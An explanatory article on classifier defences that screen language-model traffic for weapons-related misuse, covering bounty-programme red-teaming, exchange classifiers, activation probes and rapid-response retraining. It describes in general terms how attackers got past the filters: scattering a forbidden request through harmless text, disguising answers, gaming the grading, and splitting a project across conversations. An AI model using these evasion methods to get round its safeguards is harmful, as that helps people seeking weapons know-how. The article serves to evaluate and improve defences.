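4. Engineers add harmless material collected from contractors and train a language model on the whole set to tell forbidden content from permitted content.

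The list of permitted content matters because a classifier trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. If a new danger appears, engineers can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70, the user receives three tokens and then the answer stops. During training, every partial answer has the same label as the whole answer, so the classifier learns to predict from the first part of an answer whether the whole will be harmful. A lower threshold stops harmful answers earlier but also interrupts more harmless ones.

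### Paying people to break the filters

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Such a method is more dangerous than a prompt that works on only one question because making a weapon involves many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

The company invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They knew how the system was built and tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

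None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports.

The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that blocks so much should be hard to get past. On the other hand, many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading rather than the filter, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms.

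One reported attack seemed at first to have succeeded completely. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but a programming error, which better training data would not have fixed, let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show how much partial success helps an attacker. They assume the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker could look up some missing answers elsewhere, so the true protection is probably weaker.

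The filters made the system harder to break but did not stop every attack. Anthropic opened a version of it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The company reported that four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### A version that people could use

The researchers then built classifiers that need less compute, using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a longer list of permitted content. They ran an automated test of 5,681 jailbreak attempts on chemical-weapons questions, using methods left out of the training data. The guarded model blocked 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

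The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. With rules covering only chemical weapons, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations. The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when applied to the broader set of weapons in the bounty programme.

Attacks from the bounty programme succeeded about 14% of the time against a safety-trained model with no classifiers, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The 14% figure is low partly because participants had reworded their questions to get past the filters, which often made the answers less useful.

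### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that further testing exposed two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text and have the model reassemble it, or they could get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

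These methods also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may receive wrong instructions, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one could reduce accuracy even less.

The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. This made the filter harder to fool but increased the compute it needed by half. To reduce compute, they arranged two classifiers in a cascade. The first uses little compute and checks every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that decides whether to block them. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to another check.

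If the accurate classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs a third of a unit, and a tenth of exchanges go on to the second check, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

which is less than half the cost of using the accurate classifier on everything. More than three-quarters of what remains goes on the cheap classifier, so that was the part to replace.

### A probe inside the model

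As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what the text is about. The newest design uses these instead of having a second model process the text again. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations at a token, and w and b come from training. A high z means that the content looks harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

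One odd word can produce a high score, so during training the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which still indicates harmless text.

A second difficulty is that harmful and harmless answers can begin with the same words. "You will need a glass flask" could introduce a school experiment or a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on such a sentence. The researchers instead weight each position t by

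exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With τ = 1 and scores of −3, −2 and 4, the last position gets more than 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless and still learn from the point where the answer turns dangerous.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of both scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. This works better than using either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage identifies the topic of a conversation rather than signs of a jailbreak.

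The table compares four designs. A serious bypass is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost of the filter (original = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
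| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and convincing. If the original filter added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the newest one would add less than 1%.

The evidence for better security is weaker because serious bypasses were rare. Even if the newest design were no better than the original, there would be about a 12% chance that testers would find at most one bypass in 198,000 independent attempts. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, and the designs protected different models.

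Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. No tester found one for the newest design in about 1,736 hours, but the cascade's example shows that a failed search does not prove that no such jailbreak exists.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. At 0.05%, the filter refuses 500 requests in a million. If 20 of the million were real attempts to get help with a weapon, at least 480 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes.

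### Retraining a filter from one example

A company that expects some jailbreaks to succeed can try to block each one soon after it appears. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples of a jailbreak this requires. They used six published families of jailbreak against three language models, each protected by the input classifier Llama Guard 2.

The researchers took one successful attack from each family and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They retrained the classifier on these imitations and on ordinary requests, then tested it on new attacks from the same families and on altered versions, such as a coded request that used a different code.

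Retraining cut the success rate by 99.6% for the same kinds of attack and by 93.6% for the altered versions. If 500 attacks in each set had succeeded before retraining, about two in the first set and 32 in the second would still succeed.

The imitations accounted for most of the improvement. The retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks across both tests without them, and about 1.3% with the full number. Using a stronger model to write them helped less.

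Four other methods did worse overall. One used text patterns that a language model wrote to match the observed attacks. It cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold but, like blocking malware by its hash, did much worse on altered ones.

These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker could study the updated filter and design an attack to defeat it. The retrained classifier wrongly refused few harmless requests, but its training and test requests came from the same collection. The researchers also assumed that the company could recognise a harmful answer afterwards. They measured how many examples a filter needs, but not how long a company takes to notice an attack and release the update.

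Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response also fails when a single answer can do serious harm, because the first successful jailbreak comes before the classifier is updated. The method suits misuse that takes many exchanges, or attackers who test a jailbreak on something minor before using it for something dangerous. Because the new training data comes from attackers, the method also needs the same protections against poisoning as malware detectors.

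### The suspension of Fable 5

A case of rapid updating followed in the summer of 2026. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to get Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's newest models, to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

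Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It redirects blocked requests to another model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. This is gentler than a refusal because a programmer whose request is blocked by mistake still gets an answer.

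The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is comparable to the 99.6% in the Rapid Response experiments, not to the lower figure for altered attacks. The filter was only one reason for lifting the controls. James (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, reports that the Commerce Department withdrew them after tests confirmed that weaker models could do the same thing. If so, blocking the technique in Fable 5 may have prevented little harm.

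Screening also inconveniences legitimate users. Montti (2026) warns in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the new classifier may produce false positives. Cybersecurity is especially difficult to filter because, as Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, the same tools help defenders and attackers. A bank engineer looking for flaws in the bank's app may ask the same question as a thief, and the text alone may not show who is asking.

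### Holding back new models until the filters improve

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted by Johnson). He made the disclosure while announcing a separate measure, the pretraining delay, which Rojas notes leaves Anthropic's current models available.

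The reasoning behind the pause is sound, because a filter that misses one attempt in 1,000 might be good enough for a model that can only repeat a textbook, but not for one that can correct a novice's mistakes in the laboratory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers install and how they test them. But the passage on the pause gives no target error rate, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how far the classifiers fell short or when they will be good enough.

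The pause also shows how much now depends on these filters, because a company that trusted its model's own refusals would have no reason to hold back a release over a separate classifier.

### Split requests, specialists and copied weights

An exchange classifier can examine a whole conversation, but an attacker can spread a project over many conversations and accounts. The attacker might ask about laboratory equipment in one conversation, the properties of a common chemical in another, and ventilation in a third. Each request could come from a student, and blocking all such requests would make the model useless for chemistry. To find the connection, the developer has to compare activity across conversations, which raises privacy concerns and is difficult if the attacker uses several companies' models.

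A low average refusal rate can still mean many refusals for specialists. Suppose that 2,000 of a million requests concern chemistry. The 0.05% rate would produce 500 refusals, and if all of them were for chemistry questions, the filter would refuse a quarter of those questions. The actual share is probably much lower, but Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry than for other subjects, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Developers could give vetted researchers a less restrictive version, though an attacker might then steal or borrow a researcher's account.

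The published challenges mostly tested a chatbot with a fixed set of questions. They provide less evidence about agents, which may process thousands of files and carry out a harmful task through many small actions without writing a complete set of instructions.

The filters protect a model only when its developer runs it. A classifier is a separate program, and a probe is a small addition to the software that runs the model, so someone who steals the weights can run them without either. So can anyone who downloads a model that its developer has released. Meta publishes Llama Guard for use with such models, but nobody has to install it. A company can update the filter on its own servers within days, but it cannot add one to copies of a model that other people already have.
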